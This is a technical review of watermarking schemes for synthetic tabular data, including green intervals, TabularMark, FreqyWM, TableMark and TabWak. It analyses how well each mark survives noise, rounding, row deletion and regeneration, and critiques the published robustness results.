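The scheme held up better when Che and colleagues deleted columns. They explain that it repeats the mark in several columns, so one surviving marked column is enough. But the detector also needs the column that supplies the virtual key. Deleting half the columns at random removes that column half the time, and then the detector can't find any marked rows. Che and colleagues don't say whether they exempted that column from deletion in their test.

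Training a new generator on the marked table defeated S2R2W. For four kinds of generator and both datasets, its AUC for detecting a mark was between 0.50 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. The new tables were still useful. With one generator, the prediction score on a particle-physics dataset fell only from 0.703 to 0.688. The paper attributes the failure to the new generator producing new rows, from which the detector can't reconstruct the old keys. But this can't be the whole problem, because retraining evidently also removed the signals of several schemes that don't use row keys, which scored between 0.50 and 0.60.

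S2R2W's scores for identifying the owner look even worse, with an AUC of 0.01 or 0.02 on the house-price data. This test compares the score for the correct owner's key with the highest score among the other 99,999 keys. Once the signal is gone, the correct key's score is random and almost never beats the highest of 99,999 other random scores, so we would expect an AUC near zero. By that reasoning, other schemes that lost their signal should also have scored near zero, but Che and colleagues report about 0.5 for five of them and don't explain the difference.

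### What later schemes kept and changed

Later designs kept the idea that a row's place should not depend on how many other rows survive. They also still spread each bit over many rows, so that no single row matters much. But they mostly stopped using the primary key, because synthetic tables often have no identifier worth preserving.

TabularMark stores the whole original table to find the marked rows again, although its detector apparently still mismatches some of them. TableMark groups similar rows, while TAB-DRW uses a row's rank to work out its place in the key. The scheme by He and colleagues doesn't need to locate rows, because its detector only checks whether each number lies in an interval that the key allows. Sorting, renumbering or deleting other rows can't disturb that check. But the detector relies on the value alone both to find the mark and to read it, so a small change to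 the number can erase the mark directly.

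## Marks written into individual values

Deleting rows weakens a mark written into individual values only gradually, because the detector checks each value on its own. Noise and rounding can damage the mark because most of these schemes store it in the digits that matter least to the user, and those digits change first.

### Least significant bits

The one-cent scheme belongs to the oldest family of table watermarks, which includes Agrawal and Kiernan's 2002 scheme. These watermarks use a number's least significant bits, the last digits of its binary form. The last bit determines whether a whole number is odd or even. *TabularMark* (2024), by Zheng, Xia and colleagues, describes later schemes that wrote several bits into each value.

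Suppose someone adds noise with a standard deviation of one cent to every amount in the company's table and rounds the results to whole cents. About 49.5% of the amounts then move by an odd number of cents, which flips their last bit. This is so close to 50%, where no signal would remain, that the z-score falls from 100 to about 1, even though no customer's yearly spending has changed by more than a few cents.

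The owner can use a higher bit instead. The second-lowest bit changes every two cents and the next one every four, so each step up doubles the noise the mark can survive. It also doubles the change embedding makes to the data.

Rounding to whole dollars erases the mark because every amount then ends in zero, which is even, while the key specifies an even digit in only about half the rows.

### Green intervals

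A method by He and colleagues uses narrow intervals instead of odd and even digits. It rescales each column to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then uses only the part of each number after the decimal point. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 2m equal intervals, groups these into neighbouring pairs, and secretly picks one interval of each pair at random as "green", a term borrowed from text watermarks. A value in a green interval stays as it is. Any other value becomes a random number from the nearest green interval. In the paper's example with m = 5, a value of 0.21 falls outside the green intervals and becomes a number between 0.3 and 0.4, such as 0.31. No value moves by more than 1/m.

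About half the values in an unmarked column are green by chance, compared with all of them in a marked column. The detector computes a z-score for each column, squares the scores and adds them up. It then compares the total with the chi-squared distribution, which describes such sums for unmarked data.

The 50% rule fails in columns where many rows share the same value, because those rows are either all green or all red. He and colleagues therefore leave such columns unmarked. In tables generated by TabDDPM, this excluded 9 of the 16 columns of a house-price dataset and 23 of the 50 columns of a particle-physics dataset.

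Most of the experiments use m = 1,000, which makes each interval 1/2,000 of a standard deviation wide. If yearly spending has a standard deviation of $2,000, the intervals are $1 wide and no amount changes by more than $2. The loss of utility is correspondingly small. Across three generators and six datasets, the largest drop in a prediction score was from 0.575 to 0.554, and no other drop exceeded 0.006.

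### Interval width and noise

To see how much noise such a mark can take, suppose that green and red intervals alternate, that each has width w, and that the marked values are spread evenly over the green ones. Let g(x) be +1 in green intervals and −1 in red ones. This is a square wave, which equals a sum of sine waves:

g(x) = Σ (4/πk) sin(kπx/w), for k = 1, 3, 5, …

Gaussian noise with standard deviation s blurs the pattern. On average, it multiplies the k-th sine wave by exp(−k²π²s²/(2w²)), so the finest waves fade first. Comparing the blurred pattern with the original gives the share of the signal that survives:

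share = Σ 8/(π²k²) · exp(−k²π²s²/(2w²)), for k = 1, 3, 5, …

Without noise, the sum is 1. As in the alteration rule, the z-score shrinks in proportion to the surviving signal.

Strict alternation is a simplification. The real scheme picks one interval of each pair at random, so two green intervals are sometimes adjacent, and these wider stretches tolerate more noise. The last column gives a rough calculation for the real pattern.

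| Noise (s) | Signal left, alternating intervals | Signal left, one random interval per pair |
|---|---|---|
| w/4 | 60% | 70% |
| w/2 | 24% | 40% |
| w | 0.6% | 10% |
| 2w | almost none | 1% |

In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the scheme reached a z-score of 172 on the Magic dataset. At least 1.8% of the signal has to survive to keep that score above 3.1, the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. With the real pattern, this limits the noise to about 1.7 interval widths. An owner who expects noise of 10% of a standard deviation therefore needs intervals at least 6% of a standard deviation wide, more than 100 times the width He and colleagues used. About half the values would then move by roughly 5% of a standard deviation, which is no longer negligible.

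Gaussian noise reduced the z-score from 172.20 to 0.03 on Magic and to 0.00 on the other four datasets. In a different noise test, the z-score fell to 1.09 on Magic and from 123.28 to 13.29 on Drybean. Che and colleagues also found that the scheme's AUC fell rapidly as they added noise.

### Why the original tests found the mark robust

He and colleagues support their conclusion that their watermark resists noise well with a theorem. They first prove that as the intervals get narrower, the chance that noise moves a marked value out of the green intervals approaches one half, whatever continuous distribution the noise has. They then treat one half as the upper limit on the attacker's chance of success with each value. They show that under this limit, the attacker has to add noise to nearly all the cells in a large table before the detector is likely to miss the mark.

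The mathematics is sound, but half the values in unmarked data are also red, so a marked value that ends up red half the time carries no signal. The theorem therefore amounts to the alteration rule that noise removes the signal from every cell it alters, and the mark survives only in the remaining cells.

He and colleagues added noise to 95% of the cells in the six real datasets and left the other 5% untouched. The noise had a standard deviation equal to 1% of the column's. Where the intervals were 1/2,000 of the column's standard deviation wide, the noise was 20 times as wide as an interval, enough to erase the signal in every cell it reached. AUC still stayed at 0.999 or above because the untouched cells were all green.

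In simulated tables of 5,000 rows and 100 columns, 5% is 250 clean cells per column, which gives each column a z-score of about 3.5. With all 100 columns marked, the squared z-scores sum to about 1,350, far above the detection threshold of about 140. This explains why even noise several times as large as the data's natural variation made no difference.

When only one of the 100 columns was marked, the surviving cells added just 12.5 to a sum that averages 100 by chance, which should give an AUC of about 0.72. The paper reports AUCs between 0.69 and 0.85 for every noise level except the weakest, where it reports 1.000. That result is hard to explain because even the weakest noise was about 60 times as wide as an interval.

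### Rounding and truncation

Rounding has a less regular effect than noise. Zhao and colleagues found that keeping only the first significant digit lowered the green-interval scheme's score on Magic to 14.71, and that reducing each column to ten levels lowered it to 47.28. Rounding also changes which scores can arise by chance, so these results are not clear evidence that the mark partly survived.

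Magic has ten continuous columns, so a table of 5,000 rows has 50,000 usable cells. After someone reduces each column to ten levels, all the cells at a given level in a column are green or red together. The table then has only 100 independent color assignments instead of 50,000. If the levels are equally common, the standard deviation of an unmarked table's z-score rises from 1 to about 22, so a score of 47 is only about two standard deviations above zero. The owner would have to compare that score with those of unmarked tables rounded in the same way to interpret it.

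On the Adult and Default tables, keeping only the first digit of each number didn't change the detector's scores, although it should destroy a mark hidden in the decimals. Both tables consist largely of whole numbers and categories. Cutting 38 to 30 leaves the decimal part at zero, so the detector may be responding to a property of whole numbers that truncation doesn't change.

Ngo, Ray and colleagues (2024) prove in *Adaptive and Robust Watermark for Generative Tabular Data* that truncation is more likely to move a value out of its green interval when the intervals are narrower. For example, cutting numbers to two decimals never moves a value into another interval if the intervals are 0.1 wide, but it moves about nine in ten values if they are 0.001 wide.

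### TabularMark and its stored original

TabularMark makes larger changes to fewer cells. The owner picks one column, usually the one a model is meant to predict, and secretly selects some of its cells. For each selected cell, the owner divides a range of possible changes, such as −5 to 5, into many narrow strips. The owner uses a secret random seed to label half the strips green and half red, in a different arrangement for each cell, then adds a random amount from a green strip to the cell's value.

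To detect the mark, the owner finds the selected cells in the suspicious table by matching the leading digits of several columns with those in the stored original. The detector subtracts each original value from the suspicious one and counts how many of the differences fall in green strips. In an untouched copy, almost all of them do, so a few hundred cells are enough. Zhao and colleagues marked a tenth of one column, or 500 cells, which should give a z-score of √500 = 22.4. The measured scores on four of their five datasets were between 22.0 and 23.9.

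Zheng and colleagues report that embedding the mark raised the z-score by 18.6 on a dataset of forest cover types, and that the mark remained detectable after 80% of the rows were deleted. This is consistent with the square-root rule, which predicts that the increase would shrink to 18.6 × √0.2 = 8.3, well above their threshold of 1.96. Embedding the mark lowered a model's prediction score by only 0.001 on average, while removing it by altering cells lowered the score by 0.245. Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker who doesn't know which cells hold the mark has to alter a large part of the table.

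Zhao and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they added noise to the whole column. TabularMark's score fell to 0.00 on three datasets, to 1.46 on Shoppers and to 2.83 on Adult. This is probably because resistance to noise depends on the width of the strips, and large changes to the values don't help if the strips are narrow. With 500 strips between −5 and 5, each strip is only 0.02 wide, so noise of about 0.02 can erase a mark that changed the value by 4. Noise can also change the leading digits that the detector uses to find the cells.

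Wider strips would help, but Zheng and colleagues prefer narrow ones because they protect against false positives. Two independent surveys of the same house prices usually differ by small amounts. If the strips near zero were wide, most of those differences could fall in green strips by chance. Narrow strips keep the green share close to half within any small part of the range.

Detection is also slower with this scheme, taking 0.6 to 0.7 seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with at most 0.005 seconds for the green-interval scheme. Xia and colleagues also argue that such large changes can leave a row inconsistent, especially if the mark is in a column of categories.

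### Paired columns and longer marks

Another weakness is that He and colleagues use the same intervals for the whole column, so the decimals of a marked table reveal which values the detector accepts. When Ngo and colleagues copied decimals from a marked table into an unmarked one, the detector wrongly flagged the second table as marked after they had replaced about 60% of the data.

Their own scheme divides the columns into pairs. In each pair, the key column supplies the seed used to colour the intervals of the value column. The copying attack never made this detector give a wrong result, even when they changed every value.

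They also colour each interval independently, instead of picking one from each pair, which allows longer runs of one colour. Longer runs of green make the mark somewhat more resistant to noise. When the noise is as wide as one interval, a rough calculation suggests that 23% of the signal survives, compared with 10% in the earlier scheme. However, longer runs of red mean that some values have to move further. For 50,000 marked cells and intervals 0.001 wide, the paper's formula guarantees with 99% probability that no value moves by more than about 0.012. The earlier scheme would keep every change within 0.002.

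This fits the paper's comparison, in which the paired scheme was more robust to added noise and the older one to edits of whole rows and columns. If someone deletes half the columns at random, both columns in a pair survive only about a quarter of the time. Ngo and colleagues reduce this problem by pairing columns of similar importance for prediction, since users usually drop the least important ones.

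The loss in utility was close to zero. Prediction scores didn't change on three of four datasets, and on California house prices the typical error rose by less than 0.1%.

The robustness results are less convincing. They are p-values, the chance that an unmarked table would score at least as high. After Gaussian noise, the average p-values were between 0.014 and 0.018, which passes the paper's 5% standard but would fail a false positive limit of 0.1%. The paper says the mark remained detectable in every test, but the average p-value after column deletion on Wilt, a dataset about diseased trees, was 0.087, which misses the 5% standard.

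Synchronisation may be a problem too. As the algorithm is written, the seed depends on every value in the key column and on the order of the rows. Deleting or moving one row would therefore change the seed and recolour all the intervals. Yet the mark survived both edits in the tests, so the detector probably used stored seeds, or the published description differs from the code.

B2Mark also uses green and red lists, but it encodes a string of bits, so the owner can tell buyers apart. Che and colleagues tested it alongside the green-interval scheme and TabularMark, making each mark as strong as they could within their one-point limit on lost utility. The AUC for detecting the marks fell rapidly under noise for all three schemes. B2Mark did slightly better than the other two after a new generator was trained on the marked table, but its AUC was only 0.56 to 0.60.

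Che and colleagues also report that all three schemes weakened under row deletion. This is puzzling for the green-interval scheme, because four fully marked columns of 14,581 rows would start with a z-score of about 240, and deleting 90% of the rows would still leave a score of 76. They tested 100,000 keys, but that raises the highest score expected by chance only to a little over 4. The marks in their test were probably much weaker than a full green-interval mark.

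### Why categories leave less room

Zheng and colleagues give a simple example of how a least-significant-bit scheme damages a column of categories. If the categories have codes from 0 to 6, changing the last bit of 6 produces 7, which isn't a valid code. Even when the new code is valid, it represents a different category.

A mark needs the same number of changes in a yes/no column as in a numeric one. In a column of 5,000 rows, a z-score of 5 requires 53.5% of the values to match the key instead of 50%, so the owner has to change about 177 of them. In a column of spending, each change can be one cent, but in a yes/no column each change makes an answer wrong.

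*Observation-Level Watermarking and Detection for Tabular Data* (2026) reports the correlation between marked columns and the originals. With 5,000 rows, it was 0.96 for normally distributed numbers but only 0.68 for an evenly split yes/no column. If the column stays evenly split, a correlation of 0.68 means that about 16% of the answers have changed. The correlation depends on more than whether the data are continuous, since evenly spread continuous numbers reached only 0.895, while one kind of count data reached 0.958.

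Marking individual values distorts rare categories most. Suppose 100 of 5,000 patients have a disease, and the owner changes 177 randomly chosen entries that don't match the key. Nearly all of these belong to healthy patients, so the number of recorded cases rises from 100 to about 270.

TabularMark replaces selected categories with others from a secret green list, so it does some of this damage. The green-interval scheme needs decimals and, as *MUSE* points out, can't mark a table that contains only categories. Ngo and colleagues mark the continuous columns and leave the categorical ones unchanged, so a buyer can pass on the categorical columns alone without any watermark.

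## Marks written into the sizes of groups

A watermark can be stored in the number of rows of each kind, which leaves every row believable. Adding a plausible patient who has a disease doesn't make any entry false, whereas changing a healthy patient's diagnosis does. This method works for categories as well as numbers, and it needs no primary key because the detector only has to sort rows into groups and count them. Shehab and colleagues also divided tables into groups, but they stored each bit in the values inside a group rather than in its size.

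The size of a single group is weak evidence of a mark, because the detector doesn't have the unmarked size to compare it with. Two recent schemes therefore compare pairs of groups. FreqyWM makes the difference between the two sizes a multiple of a secret number, while TableMark makes one group larger than the other.

Suppose group A has 140 rows and group B has 100. The difference is 40, a multiple of 20. If someone deletes one row from A, the difference becomes 39, which is not a multiple of 20, but A is still much larger than B. If B stayed the same size, A would have to lose more than 40 rows to become the smaller group.

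### FreqyWM and exact remainders

İşler, Cabana and colleagues (2023), in *FreqyWM*, use any value that repeats in a table, such as the website in a browsing log. The owner counts how often each value appears and computes a secret number s for every pair of values i and j:

s = H(i ‖ H(R ‖ j)) mod z.

R is the owner's secret, H is a hash function, and z caps the size of s. The owner then picks as many pairs as a limit on total distortion allows, using each value only once. For each pair, the owner adds or removes rows until the difference between the two values' counts is a multiple of s.

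In the paper's example, YouTube appears 1,098 times, Instagram appears 537 times, and s is 129. The difference of 561 leaves a remainder of 45 when divided by 129. The owner removes 23 YouTube rows and adds 22 Instagram rows, which gives 1,075 and 559. The new difference is 516, or 4 × 129. Both counts now leave the same remainder, 43, when divided by 129, which mathematicians call a congruence.

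The detector recomputes s for each chosen pair and accepts the pair if

(count of i − count of j) mod s ≤ t,

where t is a tolerance that the owner sets. It declares the table marked if at least k pairs pass.

FreqyWM also preserves the ranking of the values, so YouTube stays the most visited site. In a test on artificial data, the marked counts were 99.9998% similar to the originals. When İşler and colleagues applied Shehab and colleagues' method to the same counts, it changed the rank of 998 of the 1,000 values. But to keep the ranking, neither count may move past its neighbour, so s can be at most about twice the gap to the nearest neighbour. A table whose values are about equally common has almost no room for a mark. In the age column of the Adult census table, FreqyWM found only 21 usable pairs among 73 ages.

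IMDEA Networks (2025), the Madrid research institute where FreqyWM originated, has since built it into the toolbox of DataBri-X, a European data-sharing project.

### What FreqyWM's tolerance accepts

İşler and colleagues call the mark fragile at a tolerance of t = 0, because any change to a difference can then break a pair. They tested larger tolerances on an artificial table with a million rows, 1,000 different values and 139 marked pairs. For the sampling test, the detector first scaled the counts back up to the size of the full table.

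| Edit | Tolerance t | Pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a random sample of the rows | 0 | about 36% |
| Keeping a random sample of the rows | 1 | 72% |
| Keeping a random sample of the rows | 10 | 99.5% |
| Changing the counts by 10% | 4 | 94% |
| Changing the counts by 90% | 4 | 76% |

These high shares mean little without the share that would pass by chance. A random remainder passes with probability (t+1)/s, and always passes if s is t+1 or less. İşler and colleagues report that s was about two orders of magnitude smaller than the cap z of 131, so many pairs must have had an s in the low single digits. At t = 4, every pair with an s of 5 or less passes regardless of what has happened to the table.

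Sampling probably erased most of the mark, because the results look like chance. Each value in this table appears in 1,000 rows on average. After someone keeps half the rows and the detector doubles the counts, the difference between two such counts is typically off by about 45, so its remainder when divided by a small s is practically random. Raising t from 0 to 1 doubles the number of accepted remainders, so with random remainders it should also double the share of accepted pairs. That share rose from 36% to 72%.

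The evidence is better for edits that keep the ranking. İşler and colleagues also ran the detector on an unmarked table for these edits, and found settings that distinguished the unmarked table from the edited marked tables. The mildest edit changed counts by at most 1% of the gap to the next value and left about 90% of pairs intact at t = 0. However, it rounded each change down to a whole number of rows, so counts stayed the same wherever the gap was under 100 rows.

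The paper's analysis of false positives has a related problem. It gives t/s as the chance that an unmarked pair passes, which is zero when t = 0. But when t = 0 and s = 2, an unmarked pair passes half the time, because half of all differences are even.

The tolerance is also one-sided. In the example with 140 and 100 rows and s = 20, losing one row from B raises the remainder to 1, while losing one row from A changes it to 19. The table below gives rough chances that this pair passes after someone deletes 5% of the rows at random.

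| Accepted differences | Marked pair after deletion | Unmarked pair |
|---|---|---|
| Exact multiples of 20 | 10% | 5% |
| Up to 4 above a multiple (t = 4) | 30% | 25% |
| Up to 4 above or below a multiple | 74% | 45% |

So a congruence can survive deletion if s is large enough, much as wider intervals help a mark in individual values survive noise. With s = 100 and a tolerance of ten rows either way, a pair of this size would pass about 99% of the time after the same deletion, and an unmarked pair would pass 21% of the time. But embedding the mark could then require changing each count by up to 25 rows, which would often break the ranking rule.

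### TableMark and the order of two groups

Watermarks based on relative counts are older than either scheme. Xiang and Huang (2007) marked audio by changing how many samples fall into neighbouring ranges of loudness, because those counts hardly change relative to one another when someone crops or stretches a recording.

TableMark, by Xia and colleagues, applies a similar idea to synthetic tables. A neural network first converts each row of the original table into a short list of numbers, placing similar rows close together. A standard clustering algorithm then divides the rows into 256 clusters. Clusters usually have some space between them, so a small change to a row rarely moves it into another cluster.

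A 32-bit payload needs 32 pairs of clusters. Xia and colleagues select the 64 clusters whose sizes are most alike, then use the secret key to shuffle them into pairs. Because the sizes are similar, reversing which cluster in a pair is larger means changing only a few rows. The secret pairing stops an attacker from working out which cluster is supposed to be larger than which.

In each pair, the bit is 0 if the first cluster is at least as large as the second, and 1 if it is smaller. The original table therefore already encodes a string of bits. Xia and colleagues give each buyer a string close to the original, so that few pairs have to be reversed. The buyers' strings differ from each other in at least seven bits, so a string with three wrong bits can still be matched to the right buyer.

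For each buyer, an optimisation program calculates a target size for every cluster. The targets must put each pair in the right order with a large enough gap, keep the total number of rows the same, and otherwise stay as close as possible to the original sizes. A generator then produces the required number of rows for each cluster. The scheme doesn't alter any row to carry the mark, so it can't create an impossible combination of values the way editing single cells can.

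To read the mark, the owner runs the suspicious table through the same neural network, assigns each row to the nearest stored cluster centre, and counts the rows in each cluster. Comparing the counts of paired clusters gives 32 bits, which the owner checks against the list of buyers. In the paper's tests, decoding took two to six seconds, and producing a marked table took less than three minutes. The slowest step of the one-time preparation, simulating possible edits, took 62 to 87 minutes.

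### How large the gap has to be

An edit flips a bit if it reverses the order of the two clusters. Xia and colleagues treat the difference between the surviving sizes as normally distributed, which gives

chance of a wrong bit = Φ(−mean / standard deviation).

The mean and standard deviation are those of the surviving difference, measured in the direction the bit requires. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

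Suppose someone deletes a random fraction q of the rows, and every surviving row stays in its cluster. For clusters of sizes a and b, the difference in size after deletion has mean (1−q)(a−b) and standard deviation √(q(1−q)(a+b)). With 5% deletion, these formulas give the following results.

| Cluster sizes | Mean surviving difference | Standard deviation | Chance of a wrong bit |
|---|---|---|---|
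| 101 and 99 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 27% |
| 104 and 96 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 0.7% |
| 110 and 90 | 19 | 3.1 | less than one in a billion |
| 140 and 100 | 38 | 3.4 | practically zero |

The owner can also use the formula in reverse. By default, Xia and colleagues want to miss the right buyer at most 0.1% of the time while tolerating three wrong bits out of 32. Each bit may then be wrong about 1.4% of the time, which requires the mean to be at least 2.2 standard deviations. In the simple case above, the gap has to satisfy

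a − b ≥ 2.2 × √(q(a+b)/(1−q)).

For two clusters with 200 rows in total, this means a gap of 8 rows to withstand 5% deletion, 12 rows for 10% and 32 rows for 50%. Smaller clusters need a larger gap relative to their size. The Electric dataset in the paper's tests has 9,000 rows, or about 35 per cluster, so it needs a gap of nearly a fifth of a cluster to withstand 10% deletion. The Beijing dataset has about 147 rows per cluster and needs a gap of only a tenth of a cluster to withstand the same deletion.

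In practice, some rows also end up in the wrong cluster. This can happen even without an attack, because the neural network doesn't recover exactly the numbers from which the generator made the row. Noise and altered categories move more rows across the boundaries. Xia and colleagues estimate how often this happens by generating 25,600 rows for each cluster, applying mild edits, and recording where the rows land. For a pair of clusters A and B, the mean difference then becomes

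mean = Σ xₖ(1−qₖ)(pₖA − pₖB),

where the sum runs over all clusters k. Here xₖ is a cluster's size, qₖ is the chance that one of its rows is deleted, and pₖA and pₖB are the chances that a surviving row lands in A or B.

Rows placed in the wrong cluster shrink the difference in size between paired clusters and add random variation to it. If a fifth of the rows in every cluster were scattered evenly over the other clusters, the pair that needed a gap of 12 rows to survive 10% deletion would need a gap of about 28.

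In the paper's tests, using more clusters made the mark more robust and the data more accurate, but also made it slightly easier to tell whether a given person was in the original table. On Electric, the AUC of an attack that tries to do this rose from 0.530 with 64 clusters to 0.567 with 512.

### The comparison by Xia and colleagues

Xia and colleagues tested TableMark, FreqyWM, TabularMark and TabWak on four datasets (Beijing, Electric, Phishing and Shoppers). Each scheme had to identify one of 1,000 buyers from a 32-bit payload, and its score is the share of 100 trials in which it identified the right buyer. The attacks, at 5% strength, included three kinds of noise, altered categories, random deletion, duplicated rows and a milder form of regeneration that rebuilds each row from a noisy version of itself.

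| Scheme | No attack | 5% attacks | Full resynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableMark | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00 |
| TabularMark | 1.00 | close to 1.00 | 0.00 |
| FreqyWM | 1.00 on three datasets | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TabWak | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

FreqyWM couldn't embed 32 bits in Phishing at all. Xia and colleagues blame the ranking rule and the small size of the table.

TableMark did better than its settings required. The owner had planned for noise and alteration of only 1%, and the gaps that protect against deletion probably helped it withstand more. But 100 trials are too few to confirm the intended miss rate of 0.1%, because even with no misses, the true rate could be as high as about 3% of buyers.

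The tests also included targeted deletion by an attacker who knows how TableMark works but not which clusters form pairs. TableMark still identified the buyer in 99% of trials on Beijing and Electric and in all trials on the other two datasets. On Electric, its score stayed close to 1.00 with 100,000 buyers. Only the experiment supports this result, because the formula assumes that deletions are more evenly spread than they were in this attack.

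Full resynthesis, which means training a new generator on the marked table, defeated all four schemes. Xia and colleagues argue that this attack is not a serious concern because it reduces utility too much, by more than 30% on every dataset. But in their own figures for counting queries that match about 1% of the rows, the error rose only 18% on Electric, from 0.261 to 0.308, while it more than doubled on Beijing, from 0.232 to 0.478.

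TableMark's main advantage over TabularMark is that it keeps the data more useful. On Phishing, whose columns are all categorical, counting queries that match about 5% of the rows had an average error of 11.5% in an unmarked synthetic table, 12.0% with TableMark and 15.2% with TabularMark. On the other three datasets, TableMark raised the errors of counting queries by at most 0.2 percentage points, and its effect on prediction scores was negligible on all four. FreqyWM reduced the data's usefulness about as little as TableMark did.

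### What the comparison leaves open

FreqyWM's scores of zero are weaker evidence than they seem, because Xia and colleagues had to extend the scheme to carry a payload. İşler and colleagues designed it to show that a mark is present, which requires only k pairs to pass. The extended version stores each bit in a separate congruence, so identifying the buyer requires at least 29 of 32 bits to be right. If an attack randomized every bit, at least 29 would be right about once in 780,000 attempts. We would therefore expect a score of zero once most remainders have changed, and that score doesn't show whether a test for presence would still have worked.

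Xia and colleagues also don't state which tolerance they used, and the tables were small for FreqyWM. İşler and colleagues' main test averaged 1,000 rows per value, and they intended the scheme for large datasets such as a 9.68-gigabyte log of Chicago taxi trips. Still, their own sampling results give little reason to expect the original version would have survived much deletion.

TableMark's false positive rate is about one in 780, slightly above the 0.1% limit that Xia and colleagues set. The rate comes from a formula, not from a test on unmarked tables. The formula assumes that an unmarked table yields a random string, which isn't true of the original table. As the algorithm is written, the first string it assigns to a buyer is the same one the original table yields. If the original table leaked, the detector would attribute the leak to the first buyer. The owner can avoid this by leaving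 that string unassigned.

Xia and colleagues also didn't test ordinary filtering, such as a buyer keeping only the customers from one region. The calculations for random deletion assume that both clusters in a pair lose about the same share of their rows. But a filter may empty some clusters and leave others untouched, because each cluster contains similar rows. In the pair with 140 and 100 rows, the order reverses if the larger cluster loses 30% of its rows and the smaller one loses none. Emptying one cluster in each of eight pairs would flip about four bits on average, one more than the owner tolerates.

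## Marks made while the generator produces each row

TableMark controls how many rows of each kind the generator produces. Two other sampling-phase schemes put part of the mark into every row. *TabWak* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shapes the random noise from which the generator makes each row. MUSE generates several versions of each row and keeps one that fits the key. Neither scheme edits finished values, so neither can create an impossible category or push a number out of range.

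### From noise to a row

Both schemes were tested mainly on TabSyn, a diffusion model for tables. A diffusion model turns random noise into data by removing the noise in many small steps. TabSyn has an encoder that converts each row, including any categories, into a list of numbers, and a decoder that converts such lists back into rows. To make a new row, the model draws a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, removes the noise step by step, and passes the result to the decoder.

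Many diffusion models add fresh randomness at each step. A method called DDIM adds none, so the same starting noise always produces the same row. The owner can also run DDIM backwards from a finished row to estimate the starting noise. This is called inversion, and it allows the starting noise to carry the watermark.

Image watermarks used this idea first, and Zhu and colleagues adapted two of them to tables for comparison. Tree-Ring spreads one pattern across the noise for the whole table, and shuffling the rows reduced its z-score to zero on all five datasets. Gaussian Shading gives every row the same pattern of positive and negative noise. This pattern survives shuffling but makes the rows too alike. On the Adult census table, a score for how hard it is to tell synthetic rows from real ones fell from 0.653 to 0.023.

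### TabWak's paired noise

TabWak makes the two halves of each row's noise match, so the pattern can differ from row to row and the detector can still check it without identifying the row.

Suppose a row starts from eight noise numbers. The generator draws four random bits, say 1, 0, 0, 1, and repeats them to get 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Zhu and colleagues call this self-cloning. The secret key then shuffles the eight positions, the same way for every row. The generator draws a positive noise number for each 1 and a negative one for each 0. Each number still follows a normal distribution on its own, and only someone with the key knows which numbers come from the same bit.

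The detector estimates the noise by inversion, reverses the shuffle, and counts how many of the four pairs have the same sign. An unmarked row matches in two pairs on average, while a marked row matches in all four if its noise is recovered perfectly.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with rows of 40 noise numbers, or 20 pairs. If inversion were exact, 5,000 such rows would score about √(5,000 × 20) = 316. This basic version scored between 5.4 and 35.1, which suggests that inversion loses roughly nine-tenths of the signal or more.

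A small error can change the sign of a noise number close to zero, so Zhu and colleagues added a "valid-bit" rule that relies on numbers farther from zero. The detector sorts the recovered numbers from lowest to highest and splits them into four equal groups. It counts a pair only if the first number falls in the lowest or highest group, then checks whether the second number is on the same side of the middle.

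Zhu and colleagues prove that this rule raises the expected share of matches when the recovery error is Gaussian. But the rule discards half the pairs, which their theorem doesn't account for. If the error is as large as the noise, the share of matches rises from 62.5% to 68.8%, but the z-score improves by only 6%. Even for very large errors, the gain in z-score can't exceed about 13%, and with no error the rule lowers the z-score by 29%.

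The measured changes were much larger. The rule raised the score on Shoppers from 11.9 to 34.5 but lowered it on Adult from 35.1 to 28.5. The errors in real inversion therefore probably don't behave like the independent Gaussian noise in the theorem.

### Where inversion goes wrong

The detector has to undo three steps in reverse order, and each introduces errors.

The last step in generation converts the decoder's output into ordinary table values. For a categorical column, the decoder scores each option and the table records only the one with the highest score, so many different outputs produce the same entry. Rounding a number loses information in the same way. TabSyn also rescales numerical columns by rank, and the detector can't recover the original rescaled values from the finished table alone.

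Next, the detector has to reverse the decoder to recover the original list of numbers. The encoder gives only an approximate list because it isn't the decoder's exact inverse. Zhu and colleagues start from that list and adjust it repeatedly until the decoder reproduces the row as closely as possible. This search isn't guaranteed to find the original list. *MUSE* reports that the search was unstable on tables and sometimes failed to produce a number at all.

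Finally, the detector runs DDIM backwards. An exact reversal would need the model's noise estimate at a step the detector hasn't reached yet, so it uses the estimate from the current step. The error is small if the steps are small, which is why TabWak uses 1,000 steps, while faster samplers need about 50.

The *MUSE* preprint measures how much each stage matters, using 100 marked tables of 100 Adult rows each and a false positive rate of 1%.

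| What the detector has to undo | Marked tables detected |
|---|---|
| DDIM only | 100% |
| DDIM and the decoder | 24% |
| DDIM, the decoder and the rescaling | 7% |

Running the sampler backwards is evidently easier than the other steps. These figures probably describe TabWak without the valid-bit rule, because elsewhere in the paper the basic version detected 9% of 100-row Adult tables at a stricter threshold, while the valid-bit version detected 94%. According to *MUSE*, TabWak's published code avoids the rescaling problem by storing the original data, which a detector wouldn't have if it received only a suspicious table. TabWak's published scores may therefore be higher than an owner could achieve in practice.

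### TabWak's own attack tests

Zhu and colleagues tested marked tables of 5,000 rows and averaged the scores over 100 runs. When they deleted columns, they filled the gaps with randomly sampled unmarked values, because inversion needs a complete row. The noise had a standard deviation of 20% of each value.

| Dataset | No edit | 20% of rows deleted | Three columns replaced | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
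| Shoppers | 34.5 | 31.0 | 37.4 | 39.9 |
| Magic | 25.3 | 22.6 | 37.8 | 25.1 |
| Adult | 28.5 | 25.4 | 27.6 | 64.2 |
| Default | 22.9 | 20.3 | 35.0 | 27.2 |
| Diabetes | 7.9 | 7.1 | 12.7 | 3.8 |

Row deletion lowers the scores to between 0.89 and 0.91 of their starting values, close to the 0.894 expected from the square-root rule. Shuffling changes no score by more than 0.1. The detector scores each row separately and averages the results, so the order of the rows doesn't matter, and deleting some rows doesn't affect the scores of the others.

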